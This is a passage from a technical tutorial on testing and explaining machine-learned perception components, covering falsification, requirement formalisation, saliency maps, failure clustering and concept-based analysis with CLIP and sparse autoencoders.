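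Before the network exists, engineers have no data on its errors to fit a model to. They can use data from an older network or set the error rates by hand, as the same group did in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). If they set the rates by hand, simulating a wide range of values for q and the position error is more useful than calculating a single failure rate. They can find where the car starts to fail, make those limits part of the requirements, and later measure the trained network against them.

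### Searching for a violation

If a car fails in 2 of 100,000 runs, engineers need about 50,000 random runs, on average, to see one failure. *Falsification* is an automated search for a run that violates the requirement. Engineers choose which features of the scenario can vary, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's starting point and the delay before the first detection, and set limits for each. An optimisation algorithm picks values, simulates a run, computes the requirement margin and uses it to choose the next values. The algorithm searches for the smallest margin and stops when it finds a negative one or runs out of time.

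The braking example shows why the margin helps. If the pedestrian is visible at 30 metres and the car must stop before reaching them, four runs would give the following margins (again illustrative).

| Speed | Delay before first detection | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | none | 13.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 6.8 m |
| 60 km/h | none | 7.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 0.5 s | −0.7 m |

Neither the higher speed nor the delay causes a collision by itself. With only yes-or-no verdicts, the first three runs would look equally good, and an algorithm would have no basis for choosing a direction. The margins show that both changes bring the car closer to a violation, so they are worth trying together. According to *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017), the introduction of such a margin started research on falsification by optimisation.

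Real searches are harder because the margin may jump or have many separate low points. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) attributes this to the nested minimums and maximums and to the complexity of the simulators. Most tools therefore use search methods that need only the margin, not its slope. S-TaLiRo and Breach are MATLAB toolboxes that search for violations of temporal logic requirements. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) notes that Breach includes a fast algorithm for computing the margin. VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a toolkit for systems with machine-learned components, and engineers can use it with descriptions of whole scenes.

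A falsifier concentrates on the worst cases, so the share of its runs that fail does not measure how often a car will fail. Piazzoni and colleagues drew their perception errors at random, so their percentages are estimates of the failure rate under each error model. They cite an intermediate approach by Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), which samples perception errors adaptively to estimate the probability of rare failures in automated emergency braking.

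The error model used in falsification also needs plausible limits. If it allows a pedestrian to go undetected for any length of time, the search will soon find a run in which the pedestrian is never detected. Any camera-based brake would fail in that run, so the engineers learn nothing from it. If the search finds no violation, one may still exist.

### Requirements satisfied without a test

The formula G[0,60] (d < 20 ⇒ F[0,0.5] braking) requires braking only when a pedestrian is within 20 metres. "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so its margin is the larger of A's margin with the sign reversed and B's margin. If the nearest pedestrian stays 35 metres away throughout the run, the formula has a margin of at least 15, which looks excellent even though the brakes were never needed. Logicians call a requirement *vacuously* satisfied when its precondition never holds.

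In this case the margin still gives a search some guidance, because it falls as the pedestrian's distance approaches 20 metres. A yes-or-no precondition, such as "the component reports a pedestrian", would not guide the search. A component that reports nobody would also pass, which is another reason to take the pedestrian's position from the simulator.

Engineers can guard against vacuous results by counting the runs in which the precondition held and reporting that number with the margins. A thousand satisfied runs are poor evidence if a pedestrian came within range in only three of them. In 2017, Dokhanchi and colleagues published a falsification method designed with this problem in mind.

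### Turning English into logic

Most requirements start out as English sentences. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) asks engineers to rewrite them in a restricted form of English and then generates the logic automatically. Each sentence has up to seven fields: scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET on 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One of them became:

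"Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped."

FRET's formula for this requires the robot to be stationary if it has lost track of the person at the start, and to stop at any later step where tracking goes from working to lost. "Immediately" means at the same step of the simulation, so the formula does not guarantee that a real robot stops without delay.

To rewrite the sentences, the researchers had to decide details that the English had left open. They replaced "timely" with 30 seconds in one requirement, and "a high level of accuracy" with a probability of at least 0.9 in another, based on an expert's experience of dressing experiments. They split some requirements, merged others that meant the same thing, and ended up with 117. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert.

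FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy all the requirements at once. It found a conflict between one requirement and two others. The first required the robot to confirm a command immediately if the command was ambiguous or risky. The other two required it to use several kinds of input before confirming if speech was incomplete or the background noise too loud. A robot that receives an ambiguous command in a noisy room cannot do both. The researchers rewrote the first requirement and ran the check again, but did not report the result.

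The check has gaps that matter for trained components. It ignores probabilities, treating "detect with probability 0.9" as "always detect", so it may report conflicts that the original requirements do not have. It also timed out on several groups of requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues checked each category of requirement separately, so they could not find conflicts between categories. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), on an aircraft engine controller, adds that the restricted English cannot express "for every" or "there exists", which for the brake makes it awkward to write a requirement about every pedestrian in a scene. The engineers' industrial partner still found the rewritten requirements much clearer than the originals.

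### Translation by language models

Language models can translate ordinary English into logic without the restricted form, but they make many mistakes. In a test by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems (44 per cent). It identified 98.5 per cent of the basic facts but often combined them wrongly. For example, one requirement was that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four values. The model left out "eventually", so its formula required the output to be set immediately. Ma and colleagues then used the language model only to break each sentence into a tree of parts, and used fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula, which raised accuracy to 88.4 per cent. Every formula was well-formed, but about one in nine had the wrong meaning.

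Newer models do better on some requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, five times each. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. They chose requirements of varying difficulty, so the percentages may not apply to a typical project.

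Accuracy drops when the formula also needs quantities and deadlines. Ye and colleagues tested translation into signal temporal logic, where a model may have to convert 10,000 feet to metres or half an hour to seconds. When people checked 100 English examples for each of three models, the best two, Claude Opus 4.7 and a small model the researchers had trained for the task, each got 53 right. On about 200 requirements written by hand, the three models scored between 51 and 54 per cent. Automatic comparison with reference formulas had given Claude Opus 4.7 only 26 per cent in English, partly because this method rejects correct formulas that are written differently, so it can overstate error rates.

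The most dangerous mistakes are formulas that allow behaviour the author wanted to forbid. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 such errors. One requirement permitted manual override except under two conditions, and only 17 per cent of first attempts at writing the formula were right. A typical wrong formula was "if neither condition holds, permit override". It doesn't restrict what happens when either condition holds, so a system that always permits override satisfies it.

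A reviewer who is not a logician could easily miss this, but a simulation can expose it. Engineers can write a few short traces by hand, including some that clearly violate the English requirement, and check whether the formula accepts each one. FRET has a simulator for exploring requirements in this way, according to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022). For the override requirement, one trace that permits override under a forbidden condition would be enough, because the wrong formula would accept it.

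## Finding which parts of the input a network relies on

Engineers can measure a trained network's error rates and compare them with the limits they found in simulation. But they can't tell from error rates whether the network gets its right answers for the wrong reasons, like the classifier that relied on snow to separate bears from dogs. An *attribution map*, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a picture that marks how much each part of an input contributed to the network's output. If the map for a photograph of a bear is brightest on the snow, engineers have reason to suspect a shortcut.

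### A map of four pixels

The simplest attribution map uses the *gradient*, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how much a class's score S would change if pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter. The method that training uses to adjust the weights can also calculate this gradient for every pixel at once.

Take an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Pixels 1 and 2 show the background, and pixels 3 and 4 show the animal. Suppose a very simple network calculates its score for "bear" as

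S = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Score lost if the pixel turns black (0) | Score lost if it turns grey (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| 3 (animal) | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 (animal) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The score for this image is 3.7, with 3.9 coming from the background and −0.2 from the animal, so the network recognises this bear entirely from the background. Pixel 2 has a large gradient but adds only 0.3 to the score, because it is dark in this image. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness gives the same numbers as measuring how much the score drops when the pixel is turned black, and some methods use that product as the map.

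In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the score for "bear" rises with the amount of snow until snow fills a third of the picture, then levels off. In a picture that is half snow, adding or removing a little doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though removing all the snow would lower the score. *Integrated gradients*, a method designed for this problem, starts from a baseline such as a black image, brightens it step by step into the real one, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. For the four-pixel network and a black baseline, this again gives 3.6, 0.3, −1.0 and 0.8.

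### Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of real photographs tend to look speckled. *Grad-CAM* produces smoother maps by working with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, small filters slide across the image, and each produces a *feature map*, a grid of activations that records how strongly some pattern occurs at each position. Grad-CAM takes the last layer of this kind and first calculates how much each feature map matters for the class:

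αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. So αₖ is the average gradient over the whole feature map. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, weighted by α, and sets negative totals to zero:

Mᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose one feature map responds to snow and has α = 0.5, and another responds to fur and has α = 0.1. A position in the snow with activations of 4 and 0 gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. A position on the animal with activations of 0 and 6 gets 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, although its activation is higher. The finished map is therefore brightest on the snow. The map is also coarse. Its grid may have only 13 rows and 13 columns, which is enough to separate an animal from its background but not an ear from the fur around it.

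### Covering parts of the image

Engineers can also slide a grey square across an image, run the network at each position, and mark the positions where the score drops most. This takes many more runs than computing a gradient (196 for a grid of 14 by 14), but it needs only the network's outputs, so it works on a component from a supplier who won't share the weights.

The colour of the square affects the result. In the four-pixel example, turning pixel 2 black lowers the score by 0.3, so a map would show it as weak evidence for a bear, while turning it grey raises the score by 1.2, so a map would show it as evidence against. A grey square in a snowy landscape is also unlike anything in the training data, so some of a drop in the score may come from the square instead of from what it hides.

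### Maps that barely depend on the network

An attribution map can look convincing and still contain almost no information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first erased what a network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot help anyone debug the network.

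Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps barely changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as proof that the network has found the bird.

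Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class, but the bird's outline was still visible several stages later. This is because any method that multiplies by the input, as integrated gradients does, will partly reproduce the input. For example, if the four-pixel network's weights change at random to −1, 2, 1 and −3, the contributions become −0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and −2.4. The gradient map is completely different, but pixel 2 still has the faintest contribution because it is dark.

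*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the weight test depends on the images. Its tests used pictures containing two objects, only one of which decided the label. Guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random one, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients. This is a fair reason not to reject a method outright, because if a photograph contains a single object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both outline it. But an engineer who has only ordinary photographs still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

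It seems sensible to run the check on one's own network and images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both tests to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used weight randomisation to check the maps of a new kind of classifier. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

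### Looking for shortcuts

Researchers can test whether saliency maps reveal shortcuts by planting a shortcut in the training data. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an experiment in which every training image of a car, and none of a cat, had a white marker, five pixels square, in the top left corner. On test images with the marker, the brightest point of the gradient map fell on the marker 96 per cent of the time, and the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map always did.

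Shortcuts are harder to find when the marker is missing from the image. In the same experiment, Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner of 92 per cent of clean images, compared with 56 per cent for the gradient map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found Grad-CAM less helpful with a network that had learned to use a red patch to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and the Grad-CAM map of such an image did not reveal why. The paper found the patch by tracing the error to the training images that had influenced it most. An engineer should therefore not expect a map of a failed image to show a feature whose absence caused the failure. The researchers in both experiments knew what they were looking for, and anyone who did not would be puzzled by a bright empty corner.

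Some shortcuts appear in only a few images and in different places each time, so an engineer who looks at a handful of saliency maps will probably miss them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into named regions and averages the map over each one, so that an engineer can read a table of regions instead of many separate maps. The method found shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the images, but it can only find those involving things that the segmentation software recognises.

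### Grouping failures

When a network fails on thousands of test images, the failures usually have far fewer causes. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) point out that maps can help debug individual tests but give no overall view of the faults. They use concepts instead, which the next section covers. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) introduced HUDD, a tool that groups failures by the similarity of their maps so that engineers need to look at only a few images from each group.

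HUDD makes its maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method starts with the output score and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, they get 4 and 2. The result is a map for every layer as well as for the pixels. HUDD then works as follows:

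1. It makes a map of each internal layer for every test image the network got wrong.
2. For each layer, it calculates the distance between every pair of maps (the square root of the summed squared differences).
3. It starts with each image as its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups, then picks the layer whose groups are the tightest.
4. Engineers look at a few images from each group and work out what they have in common.
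5. Engineers collect new, unlabelled images. HUDD selects those closest to the groups of failures, and people label only these.
6. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, and retrains the network on the old and new images together.

Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks. Four came from work with IEE, a maker of sensors for car interiors, and dealt with a driver's gaze, closed eyes, head position and facial landmarks. The other two recognised traffic signs and eyeglasses in real photographs. The gaze network failed on 5,371 test images, which HUDD sorted into 16 groups. If five images per group are enough, an engineer has to look at 80 of them, or 1.5 per cent. For the other networks, the share was between 4 and 23 per cent.

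The groups revealed different kinds of fault. In some, the driver's pupil was barely visible. In others, the gaze was close to the boundary between two classes, a problem that more training data might fix. One group showed eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. This is a gap in the requirements that retraining on the existing classes would not have closed. Two groups from the head-position network showed visible white teeth, which the training images lacked.

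A simulator had generated most of the images, so the researchers could check the groups against its settings. They counted a group as explained if its images had similar values for a setting likely to cause errors, and those values were in the risky range. This was true of 87 per cent of the groups for gaze, 88 per cent for head position and 57 per cent for closed eyes.

The gains from retraining look smaller when compared with those from a simpler approach. The table gives accuracy on the test set. The middle column shows the better of two versions in which engineers labelled the same number of new images but chose them at random.

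| Network | Before retraining | Random choice | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Closed eyes | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Head position | 44.1% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Facial landmarks | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% |

Training on new images chosen with HUDD improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but this was only 0.3 to 2.1 points better than choosing new images at random. Most of the gain therefore came from adding new images, however they were chosen. For head position and facial landmarks, the new images added two faces to the six in the original training data. HUDD is probably more useful for finding out why a network fails than for choosing training data.

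### Grouping failures without maps

Later work by overlapping teams dropped the maps. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) presented SAFE, which passes each failed image through a separate, ready-made network and groups the images by the features that network extracts. In effect, this groups images that look alike, and it doesn't require access to the network under test.

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, then compared 99 combinations of features and grouping methods. They caused failures on purpose, for example by adding blur, darkness, sunglasses or a hand in front of the face, so they knew the correct grouping. They measured *purity*, the share of a group's images that have the group's most common cause of failure. Median purity was 80 per cent with features from a ready-made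 network that they had not trained further, and 65 per cent with maps or autoencoders (networks that compress images).

Maps record where the influential pixels are, but blur and darkness affect the whole image. Two blurred faces can end up in different groups because the network relied on the mouth in one and the eyes in the other. However, the comparison put maps at a disadvantage, because for four of the six networks, every planted cause affected the whole image. The results are weaker evidence about local causes, such as a bag on a child seat, where maps ought to do better.

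The best combination had an average purity above 94 per cent. It produced a clear group for every cause that accounted for at least 18 per cent of the failures, but for only 85 per cent of the rarer causes. An engineer who looks only at the groups can therefore miss a rare and dangerous cause. Researchers still use this approach. *CAFD* (2026), for instance, groups failures by ready-made features to estimate how many separate faults a set of tests has found.

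### Whether maps help engineers

Direct evidence that maps help engineers find real faults is scarce. Attaoui and colleagues report that in a user study of SAFE, five random images per group were enough for people to identify the causes correctly. This supports grouping, but SAFE doesn't use maps to form its groups. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated how far gradient maps from three versions of a network helped them understand the decision and trust the classification. A clear map could score well on both even if the network relied on a shortcut, so ratings like these can't establish whether engineers would have noticed one.

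### Changing the image to test a suspicion

If engineers suspect that a classifier relies on snow, they can change the background and measure the drop in accuracy. They cut the animals out of labelled test images, paste them onto other backgrounds and run the classifier again. The label stays the same, so nobody has to label the new images. A thorough test uses both animals on both backgrounds. With invented numbers, the accuracy might be:

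| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Bears | 97% | 61% |
| Dogs | 58% | 96% |

This classifier relies on the background, but its accuracy on the original test images could still be high if most of the bears were on snow and most of the dogs on grass.

Cutting and pasting leaves visible edges, which can themselves cause errors. Engineers can measure this effect by also pasting bears from one snowy scene into another. If accuracy falls from 97 per cent on the original images to 94 per cent on the pasted snowy scenes and 61 per cent on grass, the pasting accounts for about 3 percentage points of the drop on grass and the new background for about 33.

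Comparing existing photographs avoids the need to edit images. SpurLens (2025), a tool for models that process both images and text, uses an object detector to rank pictures of an object by whether a suspected cue is present. It then compares the model's performance at the two ends of the ranking. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, the gaps it measured correlated almost perfectly (0.988) with gaps based on human labels. But pictures with and without a cue such as snow also differ in light, distance and season, so a gap is weaker evidence that the model relies on the cue than a drop in performance caused by changing the snow alone.

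Image generators can change features that are hard to cut out. Detect, a tool by Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, uses one to alter a single feature of a generated image. Chen and colleagues call a feature spurious if changing it never changes the right answer but can shift the network's score by more than a set threshold:

|S(x′) − S(x)| > τ

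Here x and x′ are two images that differ only in that feature. Changes to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered the score of a network that detects glasses and sometimes changed its answer. The generator cannot separate features perfectly, so changing the glasses may also alter the eyebrows slightly. Detect uses gradients to choose which of the generator's many settings to try, then changes those settings to find out which matter.

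Engineers can use a saliency map to form a hypothesis about what a network relies on, then test it by changing the input. If the maps from a pedestrian detector are often bright on the stripes of a crosswalk, engineers should remove the stripes from the test images and count how many more people the detector misses. They should run this test even if the maps look fine, because a map can fail to show that the detector relies on the stripes, and people also cross where there are none.

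## Reading a network's internal activity as concepts

An attribution map can mark the stripes of a crosswalk, but engineers can't tell from it whether the detector responds to crosswalks, to white paint or to stripes of any kind. To find out, they can look in the network's internal activity for *concepts*, which are properties that a person can name, such as "wheels" or "metallic". If engineers can measure how strongly a network represents each concept, they can check whether a network that outputs "truck" represents wheels more strongly than ears.

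### From activations to concept directions

Engineers can divide an image classifier into an *encoder*, which turns the pixels into a list of activations called the image's *encoding*, and a *head*, which calculates the class scores from the encoding. In ResNet18, a common classifier, the encoder produces 512 activations. The head can be a single layer of weighted sums.

A reader can't interpret an encoding on its own. If activation 37 is 2.4 for a photograph of a truck, nobody knows what activation 37 stands for, because training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss. Engineers can collect the images that produce its highest values and look for what those images have in common. However, *ESSI* (2026) points out that one neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated concepts. A network can also spread one concept over many neurons.

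Researchers therefore look for a *concept direction*, a weighted combination of activations that grows as the concept becomes more prominent. They first found such directions from labelled examples. In TCAV, a method Kim and colleagues published in 2018, engineers collect images that show wheels and random images for comparison, then run both sets through the network. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations, and its weights give the direction for "wheels". They then calculate the share of truck images for which a small step in that direction would raise the score for "truck".

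This requires a new set of labelled images for every concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, add that a network may entangle several concepts so that no separate direction exists. Even when a concept such as wheels has its own direction, the classifier may find the direction for metal instead if nearly every picture of wheels also shows metal.

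### Taking the concepts from captions

A *vision-language model* such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, makes the labelled images unnecessary. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained both on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption get similar encodings. The usual measure of similarity between two encodings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

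cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with captions such as "an image of a truck" and picking the most similar one.

In their 2025 debugging study, Hu and colleagues used CLIP to interpret a separate classifier, with a method that Mangal and colleagues had developed:

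1. They run each training image x through both models, which gives an encoding f(x) from the classifier and g(x) from CLIP.
2. They fit an *affine map*, r(z) = Mz + d, from the classifier's encodings to CLIP's. The table of numbers M and the list d are those that make the average squared distance between r(f(x)) and g(x) as small as possible.
3. For each concept, they write several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average CLIP's encodings of them. The average is the concept's direction.
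4. For a new image, they map the classifier's encoding into CLIP's space and calculate its similarity to each concept.
5. They compare the concepts in pairs. The *predicate* "wheels > ears" is true if the mapped encoding is more similar to "wheels" than to "ears".

Suppose encodings had only two numbers and the classifier's encoding of a truck was (2, 1). If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) and d is (1, 0), the mapped encoding is (2 + 1 + 1, 2) = (4, 2). If "wheels" points along (1, 0) and "ears" along (0, 1), the similarities are 4/√20 = 0.89 and 2/√20 = 0.45, so "wheels > ears" is true. Comparing concepts in pairs removes the need to set a similarity threshold for a concept to count as present.

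A *semantic heatmap* collects these results in a grid with the concepts along both sides and one predicate in each cell. The value in each cell is 1 or 0 for a single image, or the share of images that satisfy the predicate for a group. Engineers can subtract the grid for misclassified trucks from the grid for correctly classified ones to find the concepts on which the two groups differ most.

### Deciding whether the encoder or the head is at fault

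When the classifier gets an image wrong, engineers can use the map to work out whether the encoder or the head probably caused the error. The test requires an image that CLIP classifies correctly by itself. Engineers use CLIP's captions to classify the mapped encoding, then compare the result with CLIP's own answer. Hu and colleagues attribute the error to the encoder if the two answers differ and to the head if they agree.

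Suppose the classifier mistakes a truck for a car. With invented similarities, the two possible outcomes are:

| Caption | CLIP's own encoding | Mapped encoding if the encoder is at fault | Mapped encoding if the head is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "truck" | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| "car" | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

If the mapped encoding is closer to "car", the encoder has probably lost whatever distinguished this truck from a car. If it is closer to "truck", the encoding still contained enough information to identify the truck using CLIP's captions, so the error is probably in the head. When both are at fault for the same image, Hu and colleagues count an encoder error, because changing the encoder requires updating the head anyway. The distinction is useful because retraining one layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network.

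### The case study

Hu and colleagues tried this with a ResNet18 classifier on RIVAL10, a collection of photographs in ten classes with 18 named concepts. The 18 × 18 grid gives 324 predicates, but only 153 comparisons are independent, because 18 predicates compare a concept with itself and the rest include each pair twice, in opposite directions. For trucks, six concepts are relevant (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve are not, which gives 72 predicates that should be true.

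The classifier got 163 of 5,000 test images wrong. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, and the rule assigned 61 of these errors (42 per cent) to the encoder and 84 (58 per cent) to the head. The encoder's share was much higher for *adversarial* images, which contain changes too small to notice but designed to cause an error. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and the rule assigned 93 per cent of the resulting errors to the encoder.

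Of the 28 misclassified trucks, 8 had encoder errors and 14 had head errors, and CLIP misclassified the other 6. The trucks with encoder errors differed from correctly classified trucks by 0.25 to 0.45 on ten of the relevant predicates, all involving wheels, text, height or length. Trucks with head errors differed by more than 0.2 on only two. This fits the rule, since the heatmap describes the encoder's output. But the encoder-error group has only eight images, so two of them can shift a cell by 0.25.

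To test the rule itself, the researchers damaged the network on purpose by randomising some of its weights.

| Where they damaged the network | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61 | 84 |
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| In the head | 101 | 4,571 |
| In one block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The rule worked well when the damage was in the head or throughout the encoder, but when only one block of the encoder was damaged, it wrongly assigned 72 per cent of the errors to the head. One possible reason is that a slightly damaged encoding can stay closest to the right caption in CLIP's space and still cause the classifier's own head to give the wrong answer. A "head error" therefore means only that another head could have got the answer right, not that the encoder is sound.

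Hu and colleagues also used the heatmaps to detect errors at runtime. For each class, they made one reference heatmap from correct outputs and another from wrong ones, and flagged a new image if its heatmap was more like the second. At runtime, this needs only the map and not CLIP, so it takes little computing power. They report about 80 per cent detection accuracy for both adversarial images and ordinary misclassifications.

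Their detailed results only partly support the 80 per cent figure. For the three attacks that used the 8/255 limit per pixel, the monitor caught 68 to 74 per cent of the altered images and wrongly flagged 5 to 21 per cent of the clean ones. For ordinary misclassifications, it caught between 50 and 100 per cent in each class, but Hu and colleagues report an overall rate of 16.3 per cent, which cannot be an average of those rates. They attribute the low overall rate to a shortage of misclassified examples, but that doesn't explain the inconsistency. The test contained only about 41 misclassified images, or roughly four per class. The monitor also wrongly flagged 92 per cent of the images correctly classified as horses. The 80 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch ordinary errors.

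### Proving statements about concepts

Mangal and colleagues designed a specification language, Conspec, around the same predicates. It has two basic statements, one comparing two concepts and the other naming the predicted class, and engineers combine them with "not", "and" and "or". For example,

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

requires the image to contain "wheels" more strongly than "ears" whenever the classifier outputs "truck".

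Mangal and colleagues prove this for a range of encodings rather than for every possible image, which would involve the whole network. The solver then needs only the head and the map. The range is a box bounded by the smallest and largest values of each of the 512 activations among images that the network classifies as trucks. The solver searches this box for an encoding that the head classifies as a truck but that is closer to "ears". If it finds none, the requirement holds throughout the box. The head is a single linear layer, and the length of the mapped encoding cancels out of the comparison, so the search involves only linear inequalities. Each search took a few seconds at most.

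The requirements held only in small regions. Violations became smaller when the researchers built the box from correctly classified trucks alone, and smaller again when they split it into 11 boxes. Two of those 11 had no violations, but each contained only one encoding. Many of the violations may also never occur in practice, because a box includes combinations of activations that no photograph would produce.

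A successful Conspec proof also covers less than the formula suggests, because it shows that the head's decisions agree with the encoding but assumes that the encoding is right. The solver measures concepts from the classifier's own encoding, so a picture of a dog satisfies the requirement if the encoder gives it the encoding of a truck. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that adversarial images the classifier mistook for trucks satisfied most of the predicates expected of trucks.

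### Errors in CLIP, the map and the list of concepts

The approach treats CLIP as a reference, but CLIP also makes mistakes. Its accuracy on RIVAL10 was 98.8 per cent, only slightly better than the classifier's 96.7 per cent. The version Hu and colleagues used was 14.8 per cent accurate on images with altered brightness, so engineers could not use it to investigate failures caused by glare or dusk. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) attributes other vision-language models' false alarms about hazards on construction sites to their reliance on which things usually appear together, rather than on where those things are in the picture.

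CLIP's weaknesses can look like weaknesses in the classifier. Hu and colleagues concluded that the classifier had trouble recognising text on trucks. But Mangal and colleagues had earlier tested CLIP without the classifier, and the predicates it often failed for trucks were those involving text. The trouble may therefore lie in CLIP, or in photographs where the text is hard to see.

The affine map also loses information. It accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's encodings of the test images, and an engineer cannot easily tell whether an error comes from the map or the encoder. Both papers describe an image of a ship that the classifier labelled "frog". CLIP labelled the ship correctly from its own encoding but produced "frog" from the mapped encoding. Mangal and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect map, while Hu and colleagues attribute the same pattern to an encoder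 error. The second explanation seems more likely here, because the classifier's own head also produced "frog". If CLIP had produced some third label from the mapped encoding, an error in the map would be more likely.

Finally, engineers have to choose the concepts. The 18 used for RIVAL10 include ears, horns and wheels but not snow, so a heatmap would not directly show that a classifier relied on snow to recognise an animal. For a pedestrian detector, engineers could start with the dimensions they listed for the training data, such as clothing and posture, and add backgrounds they suspect the detector uses as shortcuts. They would also need to check that CLIP can recognise each concept in images from their own camera. Hu and colleagues tested only one classifier on one set of photographs, neither from a safety-critical system.

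### Letting the network supply the concepts

A *sparse autoencoder* avoids the need for a list. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild an encoding x from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions, which researchers call *features*. For any one image, nearly all the strengths z₁ to zₘ are zero. In the construction-site study, the dictionary had four times as many features as the layer had activations, but only 32 could be active at once. This restriction is meant to give each feature a single meaning. People name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly.

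Researchers developed these tools mainly on language models and have since applied them to vision, including an aircraft classifier (*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The name given to a feature can be wrong, so *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each name as a hypothesis to test by changing the feature and measuring the effect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared features from trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained features had clearer meanings, but in two of the four layers many remained ambiguous, and they did not always differ sharply from the random ones. Many features may also have no name. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which did not examine vision networks, more than nine in ten of the sampled features received no name.

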